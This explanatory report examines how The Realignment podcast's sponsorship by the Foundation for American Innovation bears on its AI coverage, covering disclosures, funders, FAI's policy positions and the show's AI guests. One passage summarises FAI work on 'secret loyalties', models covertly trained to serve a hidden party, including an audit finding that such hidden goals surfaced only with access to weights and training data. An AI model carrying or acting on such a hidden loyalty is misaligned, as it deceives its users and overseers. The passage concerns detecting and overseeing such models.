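# The Realignment podcast, Marshall Kosloff and the Foundation for American Innovation: how the tie bears on the show's AI coverage

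## What is The Realignment, and what have listeners been told about its tie to the Foundation for American Innovation?

The Realignment is an American interview podcast about politics and policy. Marshall Kosloff and Saagar Enjeti started it in August 2019, and it had passed 600 episodes by mid-2026. The title refers to the idea that Donald Trump's election in 2016 unsettled the positions Republicans and Democrats had long held on trade, war, technology and the size of government. Most episodes last about an hour, and in most of them Kosloff interviews one guest with a view on what comes next. Often the guest has written a new book. Members of Congress, think tank fellows, reporters and investors are also frequent guests.

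Kosloff came to the show from PBS, where he was a researcher on the interview program *Firing Line*. When the podcast began, Enjeti was co-hosting *Rising*, The Hill's political video show. He now co-hosts *Breaking Points*. The podcast's standing description still lists him as a co-host, but in recent episode notes he "returns to The Realignment", the wording the show uses for guests.

A think tank has backed the podcast for most of its run. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, launched it. The Lincoln Network, a technology think tank that renamed itself the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) in 2023, began working with it in July 2020. In September 2025 the show announced that it was moving to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank also in Washington. Of the three, FAI matters most to the show's AI coverage, because it is a right-of-center organization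 with its own positions on AI policy, and Kosloff wrote at the outset that working with it would mean more technology policy on the podcast.

### From Hudson to the Lincoln Network

In 2019 the Hudson Institute presented the podcast as the work of two of its media fellows, who hold think tank posts for making journalism or podcasts. Hudson listed technology among the show's subjects from the start, along with national security, economics and the role of government. J.D. Vance, the first guest, talked among other things about his skepticism of the technology industry, where he had worked as a venture capitalist. George Will, the second, discussed how far government should regulate technological advances. The show's interest in technology therefore predates its tie to FAI by about a year, and any estimate of FAI's influence has to allow for that.

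*Transcript* (Kosloff and Enjeti, 2019), the published text of the first episode, opens with Enjeti introducing himself and Kosloff to listeners as "media fellows over at the Hudson Institute in Washington, D.C." The Hudson Institute's *The Realignment* page for the second-season finale, an interview with Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission, gives the same credit.

Kosloff announced the collaboration with the Lincoln Network on 29 July 2020 in a post that is still on the Foundation for American Innovation's site, *The Realignment X Lincoln Network* (2020). The show had by then run for two seasons and about 40 episodes, with guests ranging from Secretary of State Mike Pompeo to the socialist editor Bhaskar Sunkara. His favorite episodes, he writes, were about Silicon Valley's good and bad effects on American society. He first connected with the Lincoln Network through one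 of these, in which he and Enjeti interviewed Zach Graves, the network's head of policy, and the anti-monopoly writer Matt Stoller about the conflict between Silicon Valley and Washington.

Kosloff then announced that the show would collaborate with the Lincoln Network "this season", its third, and that the two hosts would take part in the think tank's annual Reboot conference that November. As part of this work, he wrote, the hosts planned on "increasing The Realignment's focus" on the overlap between Silicon Valley, Washington and technology policy. The podcast would also move to two episodes a week. The season opened that day with Senator Marco Rubio. The following week's guests were both technology investors: Balaji Srinivasan, on the decentralization of media and the quarrel between the tech press and the tech industry, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data and defense company Palantir.

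This is the clearest statement on record that the hosts meant the tie to affect what they covered. It is also only a plan, made at the start of one season. More technology was what Kosloff said he enjoyed anyway, and he might have gone that way with no partner at all. The post has nothing in it about AI. It has nothing about money either, or about who would choose the guests, and it leaves Hudson out. (Kosloff kept his Hudson fellowship for years afterwards.)

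The collaboration continued after the season. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Realignment Live* page advertises a day-long conference in Washington at which Kosloff and Enjeti would explore "the future of conservatism" with guests. Garrett Johnson of the Lincoln Network was to give the welcome and Graves the closing remarks. The page gives no year, but it refers to the midterm elections of November 2022 and still uses the organization's old name, so the event probably took place in the months before April 2023. The organizers wrote that the right was "at an inflection point" and that The Realignment was "here to document it". The podcast's standing description is broader, covering the country as a whole without mentioning the right.

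### The FAI link

The think tank started in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Frontier*, and took its present name in April 2023. Soon afterwards, a new line appeared in the show notes, the text that comes with each episode in a podcast app. It had the words "Foundation for American Innovation" followed by a link to the announcement of the new name. This report calls that line the FAI link.

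A listener who read past the links to the paid subscription, newsletter and bookshop could gather from this line that FAI had something to do with the show, and from the link's address that FAI used to be called Lincoln. Because the line has no verb, the listener could not tell whether FAI paid for the podcast, had a say in its topics or gave one of the hosts a position. There was also no hint of FAI's politics or donors.

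The pages for seven interviews between 12 March and 2 May 2024 also have a bare link to the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It may have been an advertisement or a swap between podcasts. It looks just like the link to FAI, which by then had been describing itself as the show's sponsor for most of a year.

The FAI link appears in the notes to The Realignment's *Why Artificial Intelligence Won't Cause Mass Unemployment*, an interview with the journalist Timothy B. Lee released on 16 May 2023. The link cannot be much older than that, because it leads to the announcement of the FAI name, adopted that April. It is not clear whether the show's notes ever had a similar line for the Lincoln Network. The notes for a return visit by Srinivasan in July 2022 do not have one.

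The Realignment published 37 numbered interviews between 12 December 2023 and 2 May 2024, and the FAI link is in the notes to every one of them. The link is missing from the eight recap and question-and-answer episodes that Kosloff and Enjeti recorded together in those months, most of them previews for paying subscribers, and from an episode with "FAI Presents" in its title. In the notes to a December 2023 interview, the show also told listeners that FAI "flew The Realignment out" to a defense conference. That is the only mention of FAI paying for anything in these five months of notes.

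The date the link disappeared is less certain. The latest example found is in The Realignment's notes for an interview with Gilman Louie, who runs an investment fund for frontier technologies. That episode was out by 6 June 2024. The link was gone by episode 510, *Why We Embraced the Abundance Agenda*, though the links to the subscription, newsletter and bookshop remained in their usual order. Episode 510's page has no date, but the show was releasing slightly under two numbered interviews a week, which would put it around September 2024. The link therefore seems to have lasted from April or May 2023 until some time in the summer of 2024.

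It is unclear why the link was removed. It pointed to an announcement that was by then more than a year old, and someone may have just been tidying up the template.

### Sponsorship after the link

Despite the missing link, FAI had not dropped out in the summer of 2024, as its own letters to supporters show. Graves, by then FAI's executive director, signed the letters, and each has a paragraph on podcasts. In FAI's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q2 2023* (2023), dated 6 July 2023, he wrote that Enjeti and Kosloff had continued to host The Realignment, "which is sponsored by FAI". The same phrase appears in FAI's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2024* (2024), from early July; *Quarterly Update, Q3 2024* (2024), from October; and *Quarterly Update, Q4 2024* (2024), from 18 December.

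In the autumn of 2024, FAI was telling its supporters that it sponsored the podcast, around the time the podcast's notes stopped mentioning FAI. The plainest disclosure of the tie was in fundraising letters, which few listeners will have read. In a December letter asking for year-end gifts, Graves also recommended Realignment interviews with several people who were about to join the Trump administration, including Vance, Rubio and David Sacks, the incoming AI and crypto czar.

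Graves seems to have chosen the fairly modest word "sponsored" with some care, because in the same letters he calls another show, The Dynamist, "our podcast". His wording suggests that FAI supported The Realignment but other people made it. That is some evidence of editorial distance, though a sponsor's description of itself can't settle who influenced which decisions. Graves doesn't say in the letters how much FAI paid, and The Realignment also sold subscriptions and presumably earned something from books, so it is unclear how much the show depended on FAI's money. It is also unclear whether the 2020 "collaboration" involved payment from the start or became a sponsorship later.

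### Kosloff's titles

FAI sponsored the show, and Kosloff also held a post there. According to the July 2023 letter, he was a media fellow and had just moderated an FAI panel in New York on the decentralized web. On 25 July 2024, he was a guest on FAI's *The Dynamist*, in an episode about Vance and the future of the right. That autumn he spoke as FAI's media fellow at the Abundance 2024 conference in Washington, whose hosts included FAI and the Niskanen Center.

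How much a reader would learn about this tie depends on which biography of Kosloff they read. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Marshall Kosloff* page describes him as a media fellow at FAI, "where he co-hosts The Realignment podcast", and also at Hudson. That wording makes the podcast sound like part of his FAI job, which is not quite what Graves's letters suggest. He was also a guest on the interview podcast Hidden Forces, whose *How to Think About This Political Moment* describes him as a Hudson media fellow and co-host of The Realignment but doesn't mention FAI. He also held the FAI post at the time of that conversation, before the 2024 election, and its second hour covered the regulation of AI and social media, on which FAI had taken public positions. The omission may have been the host's rather than Kosloff's.

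The biographies that link Kosloff to the Niskanen Center do not mention FAI. Lawfare's *Marshall Kosloff* describes him as a senior fellow at Niskanen and co-host of the podcast. Per Capita's *In Conversation with Marshall Kosloff* adds the title of director of special projects. The Niskanen Center's *Marshall Kosloff* page also uses that title and lists his outside work, including two other podcasts and a post at an investment fund.

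Kosloff's FAI fellowship most likely lapsed around the time the podcast moved, although he could have held the FAI and Niskanen posts together for a while. Neither he nor FAI seems to have announced an end to the fellowship, but its absence from Niskanen's otherwise generous list suggests that it is over. FAI still had his old biography on its site in November 2025, two months after the podcast announced its move, and at least the part about co-hosting the show at FAI was out of date by then. Think tanks do not always update these pages quickly. In October 2025, Hudson's page for an early *Realignment* interview with the journalist Eliana Johnson still described Kosloff as a current media fellow, and by August 2026 Hudson was listing him as a former one.

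### The move to Niskanen

The Realignment announced its move to Niskanen on 11 September 2025 in the title of a season premiere, "Steve Teles on The Realignment's New Home at Niskanen". Teles is a political scientist at Johns Hopkins and a senior fellow at Niskanen. He had already appeared in episode 510, which no longer carried the FAI link. That episode began a monthly series in which he and Kosloff were to discuss the abundance agenda, a program for increasing the supply of housing, energy and other goods by removing bottlenecks and making government more capable. The new partnership thus grew out of a period when FAI was still the sponsor.

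The Realignment's notes for the premiere summarize the conversation between Kosloff and Teles, which was chiefly about that month's abundance conference and the tensions between its left-liberal and right-wing camps. The notes do not explain the move, mention FAI, or say whether Niskanen pays for the show. None of the notes from June 2025 to June 2026 include the FAI link, and no regular line about Niskanen replaced it. Listeners could infer the Niskanen connection from Teles's frequent appearances, or from the notes for four episodes that winter, which link to Niskanen's summer institute for undergraduates.

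Kosloff may well have said more about FAI aloud. The premiere is an hour long, and its title includes the show's new home. In April 2024, while FAI still appeared in the show notes, he also recorded a question-and-answer episode that dealt with "the show's future". Neither episode seems to have a public transcript, so this section relies on the written disclosure alone. Listeners who never open the show notes may have heard much more about FAI than that disclosure contains, or nothing.

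## What does FAI want from AI policy, and who funds it?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *About* page says its mission is to champion "the technology, talent, and ideas essential to American prosperity, security, and flourishing." FAI wants much more contact between people who build technology and people who make policy, so it publishes research, writes software tools, runs events and trains future officials. Frontier AI is one of its five fields of work.

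FAI calls itself "nonpartisan" in press statements such as *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program* (2026). Zach Graves, now its president, is more open with supporters about its politics. In a letter for the last quarter of 2025 (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025), he wrote that FAI was becoming "the center-right's primary vehicle for shaping America's techno-industrial future". The letter also has a "tech right gift guide" and news of an AI fellowship for conservative policy staff. A few months earlier, in FAI's *Quarterly Update Q3 2025* (2025), he introduced a science program that would build a network "on the right".

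"Right-of-center" here mostly describes the people FAI wants to reach and work with. FAI staff don't side with a Republican administration on every AI question. In early 2026, two of them filed a court brief supporting the AI company Anthropic against the Department of War, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (2026) letter for that quarter. They argued that the government owes any American company a fair process before excluding it from federal contracts on national security grounds.

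### From AI policy to "Super Intelligence"

FAI started its AI program in April 2023. Samuel Hammond, the economist who directs it, used to run social policy at the Niskanen Center. He is still a senior fellow there, according to FAI's *Samuel Hammond* (2026) page, so he has posts at both the podcast's old home and its new one.

FAI renamed the program Super Intelligence Policy on 2 November 2026. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond explained that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from spam filters to chess engines. He wanted a separate term for persistent, goal-directed agents that outdo human experts in several ways and may soon do so in all of them. Five weeks earlier, an executive order had directed federal agencies to use the same term, "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November.

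But the White House uses the term for all AI, while Hammond wrote that FAI would avoid applying it to just any algorithm and recommended that administrations do the same. He didn't mention the order. He also released a browser extension that changes every "AI" on the internet to "SI", which weakens the distinction.

Hammond pointed to several recent publications as examples of the program's work. They came out in 2026, after FAI had nearly tripled its staff in one year and after the podcast had moved to Niskanen, so they are a poor guide to what Kosloff would have heard from FAI colleagues in 2023.

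In *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, Alden and Michael (2026) urge legislators drafting robot laws to "regulate autonomy, not anatomy". One Senate bill on foreign-made humanoid robots covers machines that resemble a human silhouette. It isn't clear whether that includes a robot with two arms and wheels, though such a robot could leak data just as easily as one with legs. Another bill covers robots that walk on two or four limbs and would miss one with six. FAI offers replacement definitions in *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* and warns against terms broad enough to cover ordinary machine tools.

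In *America's Sewer Systems are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks*, Mehta notes that the United States has about 170,000 separate drinking-water and wastewater systems. This used to protect them, because attackers had to work through small targets one at a time, but AI agents are well suited to that kind of repetitive work. The defenses can also be very weak. In 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard got into a controller in Pennsylvania with the factory password, 1111. Mehta wants more regulation and more spending: one security standard for every system, including the small ones that a pending bill would leave out, and hundreds of millions of dollars for people to do the patching.

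*AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), an AI Frontiers article that FAI also posted on its own site, is more speculative. Public-key encryption lets two strangers agree on a secret over an open channel. It depends on mathematical operations that are easy to do and seem hard to reverse, but nobody has proved that reversing them must be hard. AI may be good at finding ways to reverse them, because an attack either recovers the key or doesn't, which gives a clear signal for training.

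If public-key encryption failed altogether, strangers would need a trusted intermediary to give them keys, and a government could order that intermediary to decrypt their messages. The article proposes designing a fallback now and splitting the intermediary's role among providers in different countries. It concedes that breaking one algorithm is much easier than showing that all of them can be broken.

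In *Conflict of Interest*, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman worry about "secret loyalties", meaning that someone has trained a model to advance a particular person's or organization's interests whenever it can. They cite an experiment in which auditors found a hidden goal only when they had the model's weights and training data. The agencies now able to test the government's AI models all belong to the executive branch, which has good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state but much less reason to look for loyalty to itself. It can also use contracts and chip export licenses to pressure developers. The three therefore want Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch. In another version of the piece, *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, FAI suggests the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, for this role.

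### Hammond's argument in "AI and Leviathan"

A series of three essays that Hammond published in August and September 2023, when the show's notes carried the FAI link, is the better guide to what FAI wanted from AI policy during the years of the podcast tie. The essays are about what AI will do to government, a subject Hammond thinks people who worry about AI safety have neglected.

He begins the first essay of *AI and Leviathan* (2023) with a thought experiment about cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could get used to having no privacy, shield their homes, or have the government police the use of the glasses. They could not simply agree not to use them, because each person would gain by having a pair. He argues that AI is much like the glasses. It can identify people by their walk, or work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys.

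In the second essay of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond applies the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of companies to governments. Coase saw companies as a way to save on the cost of finding contractors, bargaining with them and checking their work. A state taxes polluters, for instance, because it would be impractical for everyone who breathes the air to negotiate with every factory. If AI makes bargaining and monitoring much cheaper, others could do some of governments' current work better, and governments could monitor some things they never could before.

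Hammond next argues that companies take up AI faster than governments do, and that constitutional rights restrain companies less. If AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, the Fifth Amendment would still protect a defendant from having to take the test, but an employer could secretly run it on a recording of a job interview. From these two differences, Hammond infers "a net weakening of liberal governments relative to the rest of society".

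The third essay of *AI and Leviathan* describes what fills the gap, using Uber as the model. In New York, he writes, taxis went from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years, and competing apps took over much of a public commission's job of keeping rides safe and honest. He imagines the same happening to courts, schools, policing and product safety. In his scenario, AI-written lawsuits swamp the courts, so people take disputes to private arbitration, and tax inspectors fall behind AI accountants.

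The other danger is that governments anticipate this and clamp down, using the same cheap surveillance. Hammond borrows the phrase "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson for the space between a state too weak to protect people and one too strong for them to resist. He thinks governments can stay in the corridor only if they adopt AI themselves and give up functions that it makes obsolete. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) call these two dangers an "absent" and a "despotic" Leviathan.

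The inference to a weaker state looks like the shakiest step. Hammond himself cites a study of the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905, which found that it grew as railroads and the telegraph made officials easier to monitor. On that precedent, cheaper monitoring should give us more government. He grants that it could go either way, so a lot depends on how much faster companies will adopt AI, which he asserts rather than measures. A taxi service is also a good deal easier to replace than a court. (He calls his year-by-year scenario "informed speculation", which seems fair.)

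### Fast progress and serious risk

In the first essay, Hammond says he isn't arguing for a pause in AI development and broadly shares the optimism of the investor Marc Andreessen. But he expects frontier models to need new oversight as they grow more powerful. He warns that releasing dangerous capabilities openly, before defenses catch up, could lead to the surveillance state that open-source advocates fear. He favors speeding up defensive uses of AI.

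The third essay ends with a scenario of existential risk, set around 2045, in which engineers in a private city are about to switch on a superintelligence and no government is left that could stop them. So for Hammond, the slow damage to institutions matters partly because it makes a later catastrophe harder to prevent.

Hammond's dates now look too late. By November 2026 he was writing that frontier models were already superintelligent "by any commonsense definition", though he still treated a stronger form as something to prepare for. If that stronger form also arrives decades early, governments will have had less time to decay or adapt than in his story.

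Other FAI staff combine the two views similarly. Blaine Dillingham, who co-wrote the work on secret loyalties, argued against a pause in a public debate in Chicago, Drayson reports in *Updates from the AI Team*. In the same period, Graves and two colleagues led an open letter for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders, arguing that AI could make biological weapons easier to obtain. The heads of major AI labs signed it, according to FAI's second-quarter 2026 letter.

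### FAI Action and Frontier Legal Defense

FAI is a 501(c)(3) charity, and American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity can do. In March 2026 it launched FAI Action, a separate 501(c)(4) organization that works on energy and AI policy. FAI Action can lobby much more freely but can't offer donors a tax deduction. The two organizations share at least some people. FAI announced in *Emmet Penney to Lead FAI's Energy & Infrastructure Program* (2026) that Penney would also be a senior advisor to FAI Action.

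On 29 June, FAI announced Frontier Legal Defense, its project for AI work in the courts. Tim Hwang, FAI's general counsel and formerly Google's first global policy lead for AI, runs it. FAI's *Frontier Legal Defense* page lists its targets as "concentration of power, incumbent rent-seeking, and government overreach" in AI. Rent-seeking here means established companies using the rules to protect their position. The project is meant to respond quickly to new cases and to train lawyers who understand where AI is heading. By the end of October it had filed a brief in the copyright litigation over OpenAI's models.

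The podcast had moved to Niskanen before either of these existed, so neither can explain anything about its guests in the FAI years.

### Who pays

The *About* page names dozens of supporters, including AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which Andreessen co-founded. FAI gives no amounts or dates and lists corporate supporters together with event sponsors, so a company on the list might have paid for years of research or for one reception.

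The philanthropic list includes two funders known for their concern about catastrophic risks from AI, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published the size of two grants. The first, *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy*, was for $552,500 and apparently dates from June 2023, two months after the AI program began. The second, *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant*, was for $423,500. Both were for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety".

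FAI's young AI program received substantial money from people worried about AI, while FAI as a whole also took money from companies that build it. These donors don't all want the same policies, so it's hard to predict FAI's positions from its donors. FAI also has closer ties to AI companies. Dean Ball, one of FAI's most prominent writers on AI, joined OpenAI in 2026 and stayed on at FAI as a non-resident senior fellow. FAI staff also worked with Anthropic on a review of how its models handle political conversation.

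The grants on record for The Realignment itself came from the Hewlett Foundation, not from either group. Hewlett's *Foundation for American Innovation* (2021) entry lists $330,000 over two years to the Lincoln Network for the podcast, a conference and related events. Its *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) entry lists another $165,000 for twelve months from June 2024, the same yearly rate. At least part of what FAI called its sponsorship was therefore probably paid for with Hewlett's money.

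Hewlett's 2021 entry also lists Kosloff as director of outreach and media at the Lincoln Network, which is a closer tie than a media fellowship.

Hewlett was more interested in political change than in AI. The Hewlett Foundation's list of grants to FAI describes the podcast's subject as "a new economic and political consensus". Hewlett's funding makes it less likely that AI companies or AI safety donors were paying for the show's AI episodes, though FAI may have added general funds. The 2024 grant would have run out in June 2025, three months before the show announced its move. The timing suggests the move may have been connected to the grant ending, but Hewlett may have renewed the grant, or Kosloff may have had other reasons to leave.

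### Why there is no single FAI line

FAI has what it calls an open voice policy. Staff may hold their own views, endorse positions, talk to the press and disagree with each other in public, as long as what they say is consistent with FAI's work, values and mission. FAI "generally does not take positions as an institution".

Export controls show why it is hard to say what FAI wants. In late 2025, according to FAI's letter for that quarter, Ball told a House committee that controls on chipmaking equipment were costing American firms a lot and doing little to hold China back. That same quarter, Hammond published an article called "No Blackwell Chips for Beijing", about Nvidia's advanced AI chips. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since Ball was discussing the tools for making chips and Hammond was discussing finished chips. But someone who asked whether FAI supported tighter export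 controls could have gotten either answer.

Even when FAI staff broadly agree, they may state their views separately. In 2026 Ball filed comments criticizing a proposed federal contract clause on AI, and six colleagues, including Hammond, then filed their own. Ball and Hammond share some common ground on regulation. Ball prefers voluntary testing of frontier models to licensing, and Hammond was already looking for something short of an "FDA for AI models" in 2023. An FAI guest on a podcast would still have been giving a personal view, and listeners might have heard different views from Hammond than from Ball.

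## Which AI guests and subjects appeared while the show credited FAI?

Between early September 2022 and mid-September 2024, the show released 15 AI episodes, counting every episode whose title or notes name artificial intelligence, an AI product such as ChatGPT, or autonomous machines. Eight of them have the FAI link. The link first appears in the show's notes on 27 April 2023, for an interview about childbirth in America, and last appears on 17 September 2024, for an episode with Representative Ro Khanna on manufacturing. The show published about 140 numbered interviews between those dates, and AI came up in the notes to roughly one in 18. The show mostly covered elections, economics and foreign policy, even in the year after ChatGPT's release.

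The count doesn't cover July 2020 to August 2022, the first two years of the collaboration and about 240 episodes. This is a serious gap because Kosloff promised more technology coverage in July 2020, and the natural way to test that promise would be to compare the months before and after it.

The count is also rough because it relies on the episode notes. It includes Jacob Helberg, whose conversation was mostly about TikTok, because the notes mention AI once. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, is left out because the term never appears in the notes to his interview. A few notes contain only links.

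| Date | Guests | AI in the title or notes | Visible FAI role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Jan 2023 | Kosloff and Enjeti | ChatGPT, in a listener mailbag | None |
| 16 Feb 2023 | Aarthi Ramamurthy, Sriram Krishnan | ChatGPT and the rise of AI | None |
| 21 Mar 2023 | Paul Scharre | The global AI race | None |
| 11 Apr 2023 | Jacob Helberg | American investment in Chinese AI | None |
| 16 May 2023 | Timothy B. Lee | AI and unemployment | Link |
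| 20 Jul 2023 | Megan Reiss | AI for supply chains | Link |
| 13 Oct 2023 | James Pethokoukis | AI in a case for technological optimism | Link |
| 2 Nov 2023 | Gilman Louie | Investment in frontier technologies | Link |
| 14 Dec 2023 | John Brennan | AI in national security | Link, FAI-funded trip |
| 19 Dec 2023 | Matthew George | Autonomous flight | Link, FAI-funded trip |
| 21 Dec 2023 | Jennifer Pahlka, Michael Kratsios | Kratsios's job at Scale AI | "FAI Presents" |
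| 22 Dec 2023 | Heather Jo Richman | AI as one of several dual-use technologies | Link |
| 18 Feb 2024 | Kosloff and Enjeti | OpenAI's video generator, Sora | None |
| 21 Mar 2024 | James Stavridis, Elliot Ackerman | AI and geopolitics at mid-century | Link |
| 30 Jul 2024 | Oren Cass, Jon Askonas, Kosloff | J.D. Vance's possible influence on AI policy | FAI's own podcast |

The largest group, six episodes, is about defense and rivalry with China (Scharre, Helberg, Brennan, George, Richman, and Stavridis with Ackerman). Three episodes (Krishnan and Ramamurthy, Pethokoukis, Louie) are about the technology industry or the case for faster progress. There is one interview about work, with Lee, and one about supply chains, with Reiss. In the remaining four episodes, AI is one of several topics.

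The Realignment was covering AI before FAI started its AI program in April 2023. AI doesn't appear in the show's notes for autumn 2022. The first AI episode in the count is a mailbag from January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and three more followed before the FAI link appeared. ChatGPT is much more likely than anything at FAI to have prompted this early coverage.

### The Reagan forum series

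The evidence for direct influence is strongest for December 2023. According to The Realignment's notes, FAI "flew The Realignment out" to that year's Reagan National Defense Forum to record interviews on national security, technology and foreign policy. Pentagon officials, members of Congress and defense contractors attend the forum, which is held annually at the Reagan library in California. Kosloff released five of the interviews between 7 and 19 December.

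Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, came first and discussed the "Last Supper", a 1993 dinner at which Pentagon leaders warned defense executives that budget cuts would force their companies to merge or close. He argued that the mergers left the industry with too few companies and too much attention to finance, and that it needs founders like those who armed the United States for the Second World War. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and now runs the investment firm 8VC, discussed how defense technology had changed since the War on Terror, how it can deter an enemy from starting a war, and how new companies can avoid becoming just another part of the old contracting system.

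Mike Slagh runs Shift and founded a summit for defense investors and start-ups. The title of his interview makes the case for an American "civil-military fusion", a phrase close to China's name for getting civilian technology companies and the military to work together. He and Kosloff discussed what veterans, founders, investors and policymakers could each contribute.

Only the last two interviews count as AI episodes. John Brennan (not the former CIA director) ran the public-sector business of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems and sells to the government. He and Kosloff discussed AI's effect on warfare, how the United States can keep its lead, and how military AI had gone from science fiction to a working product in about a decade. Matthew George, chief executive of Merlin Labs, argued for aircraft that fly themselves. Kosloff asked him how they might be used in a war in the Indo-Pacific,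 and how the same automation could spread beyond planes.

All five guests worked for companies that sold to the military, invested in such companies, or connected them with the military. None was a critic of military AI or an official who had to decide whether to buy it. The notes list the guests' jobs, so listeners could see these ties, but they were hearing about AI in war mostly from people with a financial interest in expanding its use.

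The Realignment's notes for the Sankar, Lonsdale and Slagh interviews include the sentence about the flight. The notes for Brennan and George list both interviews as part of the show's forum coverage and include the usual FAI link, but omit who paid for the trip. A listener who played only the two AI interviews would therefore have missed the disclosure.

It is unclear how much the trip changed, since Kosloff was already interested in the subject. Lonsdale had been a guest in 2020, in the first weeks of the collaboration. The Realignment's notes for the preceding winter list interviews with Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, and Steve Blank, a Stanford lecturer who thinks the Pentagon is built for a world that no longer exists. By August 2023 Kosloff was also hosting a defense podcast for Hudson, another think tank, which gave him a reason to cover the subject apart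 from FAI.

Four of the 15 AI episodes came out in the nine days from 14 to 22 December, and two of the four came directly from the trip. Without FAI's money, Kosloff might have interviewed some of these people by video call over a year, but he probably would not have done five interviews in two weeks. A host who records at a conference full of contractors will also end up interviewing contractors, whether or not anyone at FAI suggests names. There is nothing in the notes about who chose the guests.

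### FAI's own recordings in the feed

Two days after George's interview, the show released an episode whose title began with "FAI Presents". It was a recording of a conversation between Jennifer Pahlka and Michael Kratsios that Kosloff had moderated earlier that month. Pahlka founded Code for America and was deputy chief technology officer of the United States under President Obama. Kratsios was chief technology officer under President Trump and then worked at the Pentagon. By the time of the conversation, he was a managing director at Scale AI, which made him the second Scale AI executive on the show in eight days.

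They talked about how people in technology can serve the national interest, whether more of them should do a "tour of duty" in government, and how sclerotic Washington had become. The notes mention AI only in connection with Kratsios's job. The episode counts as an AI episode under the counting rule, but listeners who wanted to learn about AI had little reason to choose it.

Pahlka had already been on the show that June to discuss *Recoding America*, her book on why government handles technology badly, so FAI can't take credit for bringing her to Kosloff's attention.

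The other recording is an episode about J.D. Vance from FAI's podcast, The Dynamist, which the show reposted on 30 July 2024. Kosloff had been a guest on that episode five days earlier. AI came up as one of several policy areas that Vance might affect. The Realignment's notes for the repost describe the show as "sponsored by FAI", so the word "sponsored" reached the show's own listeners at least once, in text that appears to have come from FAI.

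These two episodes are better evidence of FAI's access than the link is, because they brought FAI's own productions to the show's audience under the show's name. Other episodes came from FAI's conferences. Kosloff recorded an interview at the Lincoln Network's Reboot conference in Miami in October 2022, and in September 2024 he released two panels from Reboot, one on foreign policy and one on Silicon Valley's move to the right. The notes for those three episodes don't mention AI. FAI seems to have used its access mainly for its events, which were rarely about AI.

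### Lee on jobs

Most of the AI episodes with the FAI link have no other sign of FAI. The interview with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, is the most useful of these because Lee had a definite argument about AI to compare with FAI's.

Lee argued that recent advances in AI do not foreshadow mass unemployment. He had made this argument in a post whose web address reads "software didn't eat the world", a reply to Marc Andreessen's 2011 essay "Why Software Is Eating the World". Andreessen had predicted that software companies would take over large parts of the economy, with health care and education next. According to The Realignment's notes, Lee and Kosloff discussed how the 2010s had instead shown software's limits.

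The argument is an analogy between AI and earlier software. Investors spent a decade and a great deal of money trying to do to other industries what software had done to music and newspapers. They did not get very far in much of the economy, and hospitals and schools still needed plenty of people. Because AI is also software, it should run into many of the same obstacles, so a forecast that it will replace most workers repeats one that has already failed once.

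Lee's argument depends on whether AI is enough like the software of the 2010s. An app could book a doctor's appointment, but it could not read the patient's history and suggest a diagnosis. Better AI removes the obstacle if the problem in the 2010s was that software couldn't do the work, but Lee's argument holds up better if the obstacle was licensing, physical labor or a preference for dealing with a person. The argument was easier to make about the chatbots of May 2023 than about systems that can do an office task from start to finish.

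Lee's view is also hard to reconcile with Hammond's essays of that August and September, which used Uber as the model for what AI would do to government. On Lee's reasoning, Uber looks more like the exception, since most industries did not change the way the taxi industry did. Lee would have been an odd choice of guest if FAI had wanted to prepare listeners for Hammond's essays. His notes also linked to the Andreessen essay he was arguing against, and FAI lists Andreessen's firm as a supporter.

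### Supply chains and conservative futurism

Megan Reiss, who appeared on 20 July 2023, had advised Senator Mitt Romney on national security before founding the company SolidIntel. According to The Realignment's notes, the conversation covered how private companies can cope with the aftermath of COVID, the trade war with China and the war in Ukraine, and how AI can untangle complicated supply chains. A manufacturer usually knows its own suppliers but often not the companies that supply them, so a factory closing three steps up the chain can surprise it. Finding those links means sifting through many scattered records, which AI is good at.

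Reiss appeared on the podcast before she spoke on one of the Reboot 2024 panels that Kosloff moderated. She may have come to FAI through the podcast, or FAI may already have known her.

The guest whose message came closest to FAI's was James Pethokoukis, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, another right-of-center think tank. He had just published *The Conservative Futurist*. According to The Realignment's notes, he argues that America has suffered a "Great Downshift" since the 1970s, in which technological progress slowed, the economy stagnated and people came to expect less of the future. He wants to recover the confidence of the 1950s and 1960s through AI, space exploration and abundant energy. He calls this outlook "Up Wing", a label for people of any party who welcome rapid change.

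This would have appealed to FAI, whose mission also combines technology with American prosperity. But the new book is a simpler explanation for the booking, and many other guests came on the show that autumn for the same reason. New books also explain the bookings of Scharre, whose *Four Battlegrounds* is about the contest for power in AI, and of Stavridis and Ackerman, whose novel *2054* is about how AI and biotechnology could remake the world order. An interview show that schedules guests around new books will have some AI episodes without a sponsor's influence.

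### Catastrophic risk

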